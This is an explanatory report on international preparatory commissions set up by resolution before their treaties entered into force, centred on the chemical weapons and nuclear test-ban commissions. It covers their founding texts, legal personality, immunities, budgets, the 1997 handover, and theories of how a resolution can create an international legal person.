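# Preparatory commissions created by resolution: legal personality, budgets and immunities before a treaty is in force

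## What is a preparatory commission, and why is one created before its treaty is in force?

A preparatory commission is an international body that states set up after signing a treaty, but before it takes effect, to build the permanent organization the treaty provides for. It hires staff, buys equipment, drafts rules and agrees a budget. When the treaty takes effect, it hands everything over to the new organization and dissolves. In the 1990s states founded two such bodies by resolution, without a separate treaty. The Preparatory Commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (here the chemical weapons commission), worked in The Hague from 1993 until the worldwide ban on chemical weapons took effect in 1997. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (the test-ban commission) was founded in 1996 and still works in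 Vienna, because the ban on all nuclear explosions has not yet taken effect.

An international organization is normally created by a treaty in force, and the test-ban treaty follows that pattern. Article II, in the text of the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), begins "The States Parties hereby establish" the new organization. A state becomes a State Party only when the treaty binds it. Thirty years after its adoption the treaty binds no state, so the organization does not legally exist. Its preparatory commission nonetheless runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for nuclear explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission's secretariat, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview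 for the Russian daily *Kommersant*, that more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 facilities are ready and that 188 states have access to the data.

Also in November 2026, about 250 experts with some 150 tonnes of equipment gathered in Namibia to rehearse inspecting a suspected test site. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reported that it was the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Inspectors may visit a real site only once the treaty is in force, so the organizers planted evidence and some participants played the inspected state.

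### From signature to entry into force

Treaties like these become binding in steps. Negotiators adopt a text, and states then sign it. Signing shows that a government supports the text but does not yet subject the state to the treaty's obligations. A state accepts those obligations by ratifying. After whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, the government deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, who for both treaties is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for reaching that date.

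Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The United States signed the test-ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and the Senate refused consent to ratification on 13 October 1999. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, gives both dates and notes that a state that has signed but not ratified must still not act against the treaty's object or purpose. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains under that duty because it did not withdraw its signature.

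A state that signs the test-ban treaty automatically becomes a member of its preparatory commission, according to the commission's own account, CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The commission has 188 members. It calls itself CTBTO, although that is the abbreviation of the future organization, which does not exist yet and so has no members.

### The lease and the summons

To run an office, a preparatory commission needs domestic legal capacity, which is the capacity to contract, own property and sue under the law of a particular state. In January 1997, for example, the chemical weapons commission needed more room and sublet about 5,214 square metres and 50 parking spaces in The Hague from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) briefly describes the arrangement. If Dutch law had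 not recognized the commission as a legal person, the tribunal would have needed signatures from 162 member states, or from the executive secretary, who would then have been personally liable for the rent.

Suppose next that a builder claims the commission never paid him for refitting the offices, and a Dutch court sends a summons. An ordinary company must answer, and if it loses, a bailiff may seize its computers. A body with privileges and immunities may decline to appear, and the builder then has to seek his money by some route other than the local court. Privileges and immunities are exemptions from a state's courts, searches, taxes and entry rules, which states grant to protect a body's independence. Without them, a government could put pressure on inspectors through its judges, police or tax office, and a search could expose other states' confidential declarations about their weapons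 and chemical plants.

An exemption is useful only where the local courts honour it, so the host state, where the body has its seat, matters most. The OPCW Preparatory Commission reported that the Netherlands accorded the commission, its staff and the delegates of signatory states their legal status, privileges and immunities under a headquarters agreement between the commission and the Dutch state. Such an agreement is an act of international law. To conclude it in its own name, the commission needed international legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law separately from its member states. Dutch law could let the commission hold a valid lease, but could not give it this capacity. The test-ban commission claims the same capacity. According to CTBTO, its founding resolution gave it standing as an international organization, and it may negotiate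 and conclude international agreements. The secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, once the commission had an agreement with Austria.

A commission's legal capacity covers its own affairs and does not automatically extend to those of its successor. For example, the chemical weapons commission signed a preliminary tenancy agreement with the developer of the OPCW's future headquarters on 20 March 1996, but the lease was to take effect only when the OPCW's own conference confirmed it.

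### Two timelines

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. That day the signatories created its preparatory commission through what became known as the Paris Resolution, and the commission first met in The Hague on 8 February. Under Article XXI, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature.

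States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention quickly but were slow to ratify it. Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted 154 signatures by 10 December 1993 but only four ratifications by the end of that year, from Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The new organization's conference opened the following week. Its decision on taking over the commission's property and functions is dated 14 May 1997 in the OPCW's *Preparatory Commission Documents*, so the commission lasted four years and four months.

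The test-ban treaty had a rougher start. It was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, and IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended without consensus on 9 August 1996. India would not accept the draft. UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, a page of the UN disarmament office, says India's main objections were that the text contained no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons and that the clause on entry into force was, in India's view, unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. Australia then took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and on 19 November the signatories met in New York and created the test-ban commission through a resolution this report calls the New York Resolution.

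India objected to Article XIV, under which the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. These states, including India, took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

This drafting choice has a large effect on timing. Under the chemical weapons rule, by which a treaty enters into force 180 days after any 65 states have ratified it, the test-ban treaty would have been in force by March 2001. By the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the 65th ratification was Gabon's, on 20 September 2000. The March 2001 date is only a rough guide, because some governments might have held back if ratifying had carried immediate obligations while China or the United States stayed out.

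In November 2026 the count stood at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, 35 of them from the 44 states whose ratification is indispensable, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. Nine are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed and never ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, in order to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

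The difference between 188 and 179 is also nine, but the group of states is different. It consists of Russia, the five states in the first line above, and Nepal, Somalia and Yemen. The treaty can enter into force without ratification by the last three.

Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, the only state added to the totals in 2025 and 2026, but the obstacle to entry into force remains. None of the 44 states has ratified since Indonesia did on 6 February 2012. In a 2025 declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, governments regretted both this standstill and Russia's withdrawal. The voluntary halt to testing also looks less secure. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he meant to resume American tests for the first time since 1992. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which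 both deny. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November 2026 that Moscow would answer any such test with proportionate countermeasures.

Russia remains in the commission as a signatory state. Floyd told Chernenko that it still operates the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. The last of them was certified in December 2023, shortly after Russia revoked its ratification.

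### Why states do not wait

It is impractical for states to leave all the preparation until a treaty binds them, because they would have too little time. Under the test-ban treaty, the depositary must convene the first conference of the parties within 30 days of entry into force, and at that session the conference must consider the draft agreements, manuals and guidelines that the commission has prepared. The conference must also elect a council of 51 states, appoint a director-general and adopt a budget before the organization can work normally. Thirty days would not be enough to write even the staff rules.

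Equipment takes even longer to prepare. Article IV requires a verification system that can meet the treaty's needs when the treaty enters into force. It does not say how good the system must be, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* sets out the American reading, under which not every station has to be running on that date. Even so, most of them have to be built beforehand. The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, many in remote places, and the network is still incomplete after nearly three decades of work. If building began only on the day of entry into force, the ban would go largely unchecked by international means for years, just when its parties had given up testing and wanted to know whether the others had too.

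The chemical weapons commission, for example, prepared in two phases. In Phase I, a secretariat with 123 authorized posts drafted rules and procedures. Phase II, a period for mobilizing, was to begin with the 65th ratification and last the 180 days that Article XXI set between that ratification and the treaty's entry into force. On 31 October 1996 a second budget of 30.4 million guilders took effect, and the number of authorized posts rose to 229. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. By April the secretariat had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were already using three quarters of them.

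The commission had set 16 July 1994 as the first possible date for Phase II, which would have allowed the convention to enter into force in January 1995, the earliest date it permitted. The ratifications came more than two years later than planned, and the secretariat had to remain on call in the meantime. The work was still unfinished on 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before the convention took effect, when the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 posts. The commission took all its decisions by consensus, and its final report lists many questions on which the members had failed to agree, which were left to the new organization. Four years of preparation were barely enough, which is a fair argument against starting any later.

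The argument is weaker when nobody knows whether the treaty will enter into force. A body designed for a few years of preparation then becomes a standing institution, and its members keep paying for a treaty that does not bind them. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that a lack of money was threatening the test-ban commission's monitoring.

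Both commissions, however, took their task from a treaty text that negotiators had already settled in full, and the test-ban treaty even listed the monitoring facilities by location and type. The list of signatories determined who each commission's members were, who could vote and who would be billed. An interim AI verification body would develop or carry out checks on compliance with limits on AI before a treaty on such limits is in force. States have signed no treaty that sets verifiable limits on AI, so the body's founders would have to agree on both its task and its membership in the act that creates it.

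## What do the two founding resolutions say?

Each founding resolution consists of a short cover page and an annex. On the cover page, the signatory states record their decision to set up a commission, approve the annex and ask the UN Secretary-General to help start the work. The annex contains the actual rules, in 18 numbered paragraphs for the chemical weapons commission and 22 for the test-ban commission. The cover pages, as reproduced in FAS's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* for Paris and CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) for New York, have nearly the same preamble, and most of the annexed paragraphs are also similar. Whoever drafted the New York text must have worked from the Paris one, so the differences were probably deliberate.

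### Drafting and approval

Negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva wrote the Paris text together with the convention. The text fills thirteen pages of the 10 August version of the Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), seven of them annexes on what the Netherlands offered as host state. The Conference's January working draft had about three pages on the commission, and its 22 June version had six. According to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), the negotiating committee met 32 times between late January and late August, and 45 states from outside the Conference took part at their own request. In May the German delegation submitted a paper on how signatories should cooperate with the commission.

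A footnote in the August draft placed the rules on the commission in a resolution, to be annexed to the Final Act (the formal closing record) of a conference of signatories. The negotiators had therefore chosen a resolution over a separate treaty before they finished the convention itself.

The Conference adopted the convention on 3 September 1992. In a resolution reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the UN General Assembly then asked the Secretary-General to open it for signature in Paris and to provide whatever services the signatories requested. The signatories, not the Assembly, created the commission, by a resolution adopted by consensus at the signing ceremony in January 1993, according to a motion in Ireland's lower house to approve that resolution's terms (Oireachtas, 1994).

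The signatories of the test-ban treaty approved their commission's text at a separate meeting in New York, but it seems to have been written earlier. Kenyon and Sims, two British specialists, cite the document under the date of 17 October 1996, a month before its adoption. An appendix to the text also refers to a "negotiating understanding" that the resolution would expressly include one of the commission's tasks, a report on whether the verification system was ready, so the treaty's negotiators evidently had the resolution in mind while they were still working on the treaty.

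Under both texts the Secretary-General convenes the first session once 50 states have signed, within 30 days for the chemical weapons commission and 60 for the test-ban commission. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993) describes the first session of the chemical weapons commission. By 8 February 1993, 137 states had signed, and 92 of them came to The Hague, where a representative of the Secretary-General opened the meeting. The commission had no staff and no rules. The UN had planned to lend it three professionals for six months but could not release them, so recently retired UN officials were being sought instead. On the fourth day the commission set up its secretariat, citing paragraph 8 of the Paris text, and appointed Ian Kenyon, of the United Kingdom, as executive secretary. It used the UN's financial rules until it could write its own.

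The chemical weapons commission ended with 25 more members than it had at its first session, and these later members had no part in approving the resolution.

### The two texts side by side

The Paris column below follows the draft of 10 August 1992, which the signatories appear to have adopted with its numbering and substance unchanged. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's final report cites paragraphs of the adopted resolution, and these match the draft. In both, paragraph 10(g) covers the purchase of equipment, paragraph 18 the duties of the host state, and paragraph 5 of the third annex a free office building of 3,300 square metres. Paragraph 12 of the draft has 23 items, (a) to (w), and Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, also count 23 in the adopted version.

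| Subject | Paris text (draft of August 1992) | New York Resolution (November 1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and purpose | Para 1: "hereby established", to prepare for carrying out the convention and for the first conference of its parties | Para 1: the same, for the test-ban treaty |
| Members | Para 4: all states that sign | Para 4: the same |
| Costs | Para 5: signatories pay on an adjusted UN scale | Para 5: the same, with a sanction for non-payers and rules on spending |
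| Decisions | Para 6: consensus, with voting as a last resort | Para 6: the same |
| Legal capacity | Para 7: "such legal capacity as necessary" | Para 7: "standing as an international organization", authority to make agreements, and other legal capacity as necessary |
| Rules, staff and equipment | Paras 8 to 13: secretariat, budget, training, equipment, 23 listed drafts, headquarters agreement | Paras 8 to 12, 15 and 16: similar, with a shorter list of drafts and preparations for on-site inspection |
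| Running the verification system early | No provision | Para 14: provisional operation "as necessary" |
| Ratification | Para 14: exchange of information and advice on national laws | Para 18: the same, and help for states that are ratifying |
| Transfer | Para 16: "property, functions and recommendations" | Para 20: rights, assets, obligations and functions |
| End | Para 17: when the first conference of the parties closes | Para 21: the same |
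| Host state | Para 18, with three annexes | Para 22, without annexes |

The two texts hardly differ on membership. Each signatory state has one representative, and only nationals of signatory states may work in the secretariat. Neither text has a clause on leaving the commission.

The voting rule is also the same. If consensus fails, the chairman must postpone the vote for 24 hours and keep trying to reach it. After that, a simple majority of those present and voting decides procedural questions, and a two-thirds majority decides substantive ones. If members disagree about which kind a question is, they treat it as substantive unless two-thirds vote otherwise. The chemical weapons commission never had to use these procedures.

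### Paragraph 7

In the Paris draft, the commission "shall have such legal capacity as necessary" for its functions and purposes, so whether it may do something depends on whether its tasks require it. The phrase does not specify whether that capacity is only domestic or includes the international legal personality required for agreements with governments.

The New York drafters added "standing as an international organization" and authority "to negotiate and enter into agreements" before the old formula, which now reads "such other legal capacity as necessary". The word "other" implies that both additions are kinds of legal capacity, which the test-ban commission holds without having to show in each case that it needs them. The drafters also added the reference to an international organization to the paragraph on the host state. In the Paris draft, the Netherlands undertakes to accord legal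 status and immunities to "the Commission", while the New York text has "the Commission as an international organization".

Neither resolution gives a reason for the change. The best explanation is in *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* (Kenyon and Sims, 2000), which compares the two adopted resolutions in order to draft a third, for a planned biological weapons organization that states never created. Kenyon had by then run the chemical weapons secretariat for four years. He and Sims thought the shorter wording was enough for a commission that lasted four years, and that the longer wording suited a commission "likely to have a longer life and to have operational functions". Their comparison also confirms that the signatories in Paris adopted the shorter version.

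This is a practitioner's judgement, made with hindsight, and does not show what the drafters of 1996 were thinking, but it fits the rest of their text. Under paragraph 12, the test-ban secretariat negotiates arrangements with states that will host monitoring stations, and the appendix mentions the need for "a formal basis" for running the network provisionally. A body dealing with dozens of governments is better off with an express power that none of them can question. The chemical weapons commission mainly had to deal with one government, and an annex to the Paris draft already envisaged an agreement with the Netherlands, which the two concluded despite the short wording.

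Kenyon and Sims recommended the longer wording for the biological weapons commission as well, because it offered more flexibility, even though they thought states were unlikely to give that commission any operational role in verification. If they were right, a long life and operational functions are not the only reasons to use it. The extra words are easy to add, and they remove an argument that somebody might otherwise raise later. Whether they also change the commission's legal position is harder to say, because that depends on how an international organization comes to exist.

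### What each commission may do

Most of the Paris text is a list of things to write, buy and organize. Paragraph 10 covers the future secretariat, including a staffing plan, staff rules, recruitment, training and the purchase of equipment. Paragraph 11 covers money and the election of the first council. Paragraph 12 lists the 23 drafts. Each is tied to a particular provision of the convention, which was possible because the same negotiators were writing both texts at once. The drafts include guidelines for inspections, model agreements for inspected sites, criteria for judging toxicity and a system for classifying confidential data.

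The commission could not inspect anything because the draft convention did not require states to make their first declarations of weapons and production plants until the convention had entered into force for them.

Feakes, who had worked in the OPCW's external relations division, and Kenyon counted how many items on the list were settled. The first conference of the parties, in May 1997, adopted 10 of the 23 drafts and left 13 open. The commission had also identified another 46 issues in four years of talks, and the conference settled two of them. The OPCW still received its first declarations in May and began inspecting in June. By 2000 the secretariat or the council had settled many of the remaining issues in practice, without a formal decision, and some problems that had occupied delegates for years turned out to be fairly easy once inspections were under way. Both men had worked for the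 institutions they were assessing, and they warn against reading too much precision into the figures. The June 1997 start of inspections does not depend on those figures, however, and it suggests that an organization can begin work with many of its rules unsettled.

The New York list of drafts is shorter, and the signatories left it open. They call the appendix of verification tasks "indicative" and "illustrative", listing what the commission "might need to undertake". The larger change is in paragraph 14. The commission is to supervise the development and testing of the International Monitoring System, the worldwide network of stations, and of the International Data Centre, which processes their data. Until these are formally commissioned, it is also to supervise their "provisional operation as necessary". Paragraph 5 allows the commission to spend money on building and running them. At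 its second session, the commission had to adopt an initial plan for bringing the system into service. It also had to take over a technical trial that a group of scientific experts at the Conference on Disarmament had begun. The signatories wanted an "uninterrupted transition" from that trial to the permanent network, so on paper the commission was an operator from its first months.

The commission may operate the network only provisionally. Formally establishing it is left to the first conference of the parties, which acts on the commission's report and recommendations. For on-site inspections, the commission may only prepare. It writes the manual, trains inspectors, and buys and tests equipment, all for use "from the entry into force of the Treaty". No paragraph gives it the task of deciding whether a state has broken the ban.

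The nature of their work largely explains why one commission could operate early and the other could not. A seismometer records an explosion whether or not a treaty is in force, and operating one requires only the consent of the state where it stands. But a chemical plant inspector needs a declaration to check and a right to enter, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention both came only when the treaty entered into force.

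Kenyon and Sims left a spending clause like paragraph 5 out of their own text because they expected the biological weapons commission to have no operational role. But they added that if states wanted its secretariat to collect and analyse the information governments already exchanged about their biological activities, that clause should give it a clear mandate to do so. They evidently did not think a general instruction to prepare would cover this work.

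Under the New York text, but not the Paris draft, the commission also follows the progress of ratification and, if signatories ask, gives them legal and technical advice to help them ratify. The drafters of the test-ban resolution had good reason to include this task, because any of the 44 named states can block entry into force by not ratifying.

### How a commission ends

Both commissions exist until the first conference of the parties closes. Neither resolution sets a final date or covers the case in which the treaty never enters into force. The drafters of the Paris text could reasonably ignore that case, because any 65 ratifications would bring the treaty into force. The New York signatories kept the same provision for a treaty that a single listed state could delay, which is why the test-ban commission has lasted about thirty years without anyone having to renew its mandate. This protects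 the commission, since no vote is needed to continue it, but it also gives members who doubt the treaty's prospects no fixed occasion to reconsider.

The provision for ending the commission allows it to overlap with the new organization. The OPCW came into existence when the convention entered into force, and its preparatory commission lasted until the first conference closed on 23 May 1997, so the two bodies existed side by side for about three and a half weeks. They needed that time because a new organization cannot take over a bank account or a laboratory until it has someone who can sign on its behalf.

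The New York text is more complete about what passes to the new organization. The Paris draft lists "property, functions and recommendations" and does not mention debts. The New York drafters listed "rights and assets, financial and other obligations and functions", and they asked the commission for proposals on a smooth transition. In The Hague, a separate agreement had to cover the debts later.

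### The handover of 1997

That agreement was the Transfer Protocol, which OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997) reproduces in full. It was a contract between the outgoing and incoming bodies, to be signed by the executive secretary and the director-general respectively. One of the commission's working groups approved the draft on 28 February 1997, provided that no one objected within seven days of receiving certain letters about furniture. The letters went out on 17 March, and no one objected. The conference then adopted the protocol.

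All the commission's assets and liabilities, including intellectual property, passed to the OPCW. The commission drew up an inventory of movable goods as of the day the convention entered into force. Some of the furniture and office equipment belonged to a supplier that the city of The Hague had chosen, so the OPCW could take over only custody of it.

Cash was harder to deal with, because many of the commission's members had not yet ratified the convention and so did not belong to the OPCW. Members got back the money they had paid as a capital advance. If the final audit showed a surplus, a state that had not ratified would get its share back, or could leave it with the OPCW as a credit until it became a party. The OPCW's financial rules governed the shares of states that had already joined.

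The OPCW did not automatically take over the commission's contracts. The commission had mentioned its coming dissolution in all of them and, where feasible, had provided for the OPCW to take its place, but the OPCW could refuse. An annex listed the contracts concerned.

Staff did not transfer automatically either. The new director-general decided whom to appoint, and the protocol gave the others no claim to a post. Those who moved across kept the benefits they had built up, which their letters of appointment had to specify. If the OPCW set up a provident fund, a savings scheme for staff, they could move their credits into it. Under the terms the commission settled in February 1993, Kenyon's appointment ended 30 days after the director-general took office. Members also agreed at that first session that if the executive secretary came from a developed country, the first director-general should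 come from a developing one.

Somebody then had to close the books. The protocol created an Office of the Liquidator, to open as soon as the conference ended, with Kenyon in charge until his contract ran out. The liquidator worked under the director-general's supervision and had to:

- collect what others owed the commission, and pay what it owed
- set money aside for claims that might still arise
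- prepare final accounts for the auditor by 31 March of the following year
- return the capital advances once the conference had noted the audited accounts.

The OPCW paid for the liquidator and clerical support, and the commission paid other costs from its own funds. The two sets of accounts had to stay separate.

This meant that the commission did not fully cease to exist on 23 May 1997, although paragraph 17 of the Paris text might suggest that it did. The protocol refers to a "residual legal entity", which the OPCW's conference was to dissolve at its next regular session after receiving the final accounts, once the liquidation was complete. Without this entity, a creditor with an unpaid invoice could have found that the debtor no longer existed. The arrangement also left the dissolution to states that had ratified the convention, although the commission had belonged to all the signatories.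 The signatories had accepted this in advance, since their commission approved the draft protocol by consensus before it closed.

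## How can a resolution create a body with legal personality?

The chemical weapons commission had incurred its debts in its own name, so in 1997 the liquidator could pay its last bills from the commission's own money. A body without legal personality has no debts of its own. Anyone who contracts with it is dealing with the states behind it, and those states are liable if it does not pay, as Higgins (1995) explained to the Institute of International Law in *The legal consequences for member states of the non-fulfilment by international organizations*.

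She discusses the case of the International Tin Council, through which governments bought and sold tin to steady its price. The council ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors sued the member states in London, arguing among other things that it was only a name under which those states traded. In 1988 the Court of Appeal found that the council was a legal entity separate from its members, and that no rule of international law made them liable for its debts. The judges had good reason to treat it as a separate entity, because both the treaty behind it and its headquarters agreement provided that it should have legal personality. English legislation gave it only "the legal capacities of a body corporate".

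Neither preparatory commission was created under a treaty in force. The Paris text grants "such legal capacity as necessary", and the New York text adds "standing as an international organization". International lawyers explain in several ways how such texts can create a legal person. A satisfactory explanation should cover both commissions and account for the United States, which has never ratified the test-ban treaty but is still a member of its commission.

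### A treaty under another name

The simplest explanation is that each resolution is a treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so the title "resolution" does not matter. Under Article 11, a state can consent to a treaty by signature, by ratification or by "any other means if so agreed". Lawyers call an agreement that takes effect without ratification a treaty in simplified form. On this view, the signatories consented to the resolution when they adopted it.

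Documents that are not called treaties have been treated as treaties. In September 1960 Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela created the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) by resolutions of a conference in Baghdad. The United Nations Treaty Series, in which the UN publishes registered treaties, lists those resolutions as an "agreement". In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed after a meeting were an international agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one, but the Court relied on the commitments in the text.

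The commissions' founding texts also read like agreements. They establish a body, set its voting rules and require its members to pay for it. Ireland seems to have treated the Paris Resolution as an agreement. Under the Irish constitution, an international agreement that costs public money cannot bind the state until the lower house has approved its terms, which would explain the 1994 motion on the resolution.

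This explanation covers both commissions because it depends on the signatories having agreed to create a body, whatever they called it. It also accounts most clearly for the position of the United States. The New York Resolution would bind the United States as a separate agreement, and the Senate rejected only the test-ban treaty in 1999.

This explanation is harder to apply to states that signed later. Tonga signed the test-ban treaty in July 2026, almost thirty years after the New York meeting, and did not sign the resolution. Its signature of the treaty would also have to count as consent to the resolution. Article 11 could allow this, because the resolution makes every state that signs the treaty a member, and Tonga could have read that before it signed.

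If the resolution is a treaty, a state would also find it hard to leave the commission while keeping its signature. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice.

### An instrument that need not be a treaty

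A resolution may not need to be a treaty to create an international organization. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts that works to codify and develop international law, has widened its definition of such organizations. James Brierly, its first rapporteur on treaties, proposed in 1950 that an international organization must be "established by treaty". The ILC's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations added "or other instrument governed by international law".

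In his *First report on the settlement of international disputes* for the ILC, Reinisch (2023) wrote that even a highly informal instrument can create an international organization, as long as international law governs it and domestic law does not. His examples include conference decisions, such as the OPEC resolutions and the founding of what is now the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization. Denmark, Iceland, Norway and Sweden formed the Nordic Council in 1952 through parallel decisions of their parliaments. He also lists the Southern African Development Community, which is a weaker example because it has a founding treaty that entered into force in 1993.

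The two preparatory commissions fit this description at least as well as OPEC does. States created them at the end of a treaty negotiation, gave them a task taken from the treaty, and did not register them as companies or associations under any national law.

The 2011 definition also requires an organization to possess "its own international legal personality", so using it to prove that a commission has personality is circular. To avoid this, Reinisch proposed defining an international organization by whether it has at least one organ that can express a will distinct from that of its members, and treating personality as a consequence. The chemical weapons commission qualifies under that approach, because the two-thirds rule allowed its will to differ from that of individual members.

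The ILC's drafting committee adopted only part of Reinisch's approach. Paparinskis (2023), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, reported a compromise definition that keeps the organ with a distinct will and restores personality as a separate element. Some members had objected that words such as "will" and "distinct" were unclear, and that the International Court of Justice had not mentioned such an organ when it found that the UN had personality. Others thought, like Reinisch, that personality follows from the distinct will. Applied to the Paris text, Reinisch's approach leads from the voting rule to personality, while under the committee's definition a lawyer still has to establish personality in some other way.

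The committee also left open whether "other instruments governed by international law" include instruments that are not legally binding. According to Paparinskis, the commentary was to address this question. If a government maintained that the New York Resolution was only a political undertaking, the definition alone would not refute that claim. The resolution's wording would be a better answer, because it is hard to read as merely political.

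The definition also does not settle what a particular member owes. The obligations of the United States depend on the instrument's paragraphs about membership and costs, whichever kind of instrument it is.

### Applying the treaty early

A third explanation relies on the main treaty instead of the resolution. Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, provisions on matters that must be dealt with before a treaty enters into force, such as how states ratify and what the depositary does, apply from the moment the negotiators adopt the text. A clear example is Article XIV of the test-ban treaty, which provides for conferences of the ratifying states on how to speed up entry into force. CTBTO notes that these have met every second year since 1999, although the treaty is not in force.

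Article 25 goes further and allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally. The treaty may provide for this, or the negotiating states may agree on it "in some other manner". The ILC's 2021 *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* lists a resolution adopted at an intergovernmental conference as one such manner, provided that the resolution reflects the agreement of the states concerned. Under the guide, provisional application creates a binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise.

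The argument for the test-ban commission starts from the treaty, which provides for an organization with a technical secretariat in Article II and a monitoring system in Article IV. In New York the signatories agreed to start both early. They called the commission's staff the Provisional Technical Secretariat and instructed the commission to supervise the "provisional operation" of the monitoring stations. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty also mention a preparatory commission, whose drafts the first conference has to consider, so the negotiators evidently thought preparation had to happen before entry into force.

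But mentioning a commission does not create it. If the signatories had applied Article II provisionally, there would now be a provisional organization with a 51-member executive council, and no such council exists. The resolution created a separate body, with its own rules on voting, costs and dissolution and without the organization's power to inspect. Provisional application may describe the monitoring network fairly well, but it does not explain how the commission that runs it came to exist.

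For the chemical weapons commission the explanation fails almost completely, because its members applied no part of the convention's verification system early.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, is another reason for doubt. States applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948. Reinisch recalls that it at first counted only as a forum for trade negotiations among its parties and gradually evolved into an international organization. Provisional application can last for decades, but GATT's did not create a legal person at the outset.

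Early application would also make membership less secure for a state that never ratifies. Under Article 25(2), a state ends provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Senate's vote would not have released the United States, because a parliament's refusal is not such a notice, but a letter from the government would have. Under the 2021 guide, obligations that arose before the notice normally survive it, which reduces the problem a little. Lawyers for a preparatory commission would still have good reason to prefer the view that the resolution is a separate agreement.

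### Functions and powers

In September 1948 gunmen killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, even a non-member. The Court first had to decide whether the UN was an international legal person. Its 1949 advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, is still the usual starting point for discussing the legal personality of international organizations.

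No clause of the UN Charter grants international personality. Article 104 gives the UN "such legal capacity as may be necessary for the exercise of its functions", and only in the territory of its members. The Court therefore looked at the tasks the founders had given the UN. Members had to assist it and to accept and carry out decisions of the Security Council. It also had privileges and immunities and could conclude agreements. Reinisch quotes the Court as finding that the UN was "in fact exercising and enjoying" functions and rights that only a large measure of international personality could explain.

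This reasoning also fits the Paris text, because its paragraph 7 uses almost the same formula as Article 104. If the formula was compatible with international personality for the UN, it was compatible with it for the chemical weapons commission. The ILC's commentary to its 2011 articles likewise states that clauses like Article 104 usually only oblige members to recognize an organization in their domestic law, and that its international personality does not depend on them. The commission's international personality therefore depends on its tasks, which included the headquarters agreement with the Netherlands.

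Scholars disagree about why functions have this effect, and Reinisch sorts them into three groups:

- According to the "will theory", which he illustrates with the Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin, personality comes from the express or implied will of the founders.
- According to the "objective personality theory", which the Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted developed in 1964, an organization has personality because it exists.
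- Jan Klabbers takes a middle course, on which lawyers may presume personality once an organization performs acts that require it.

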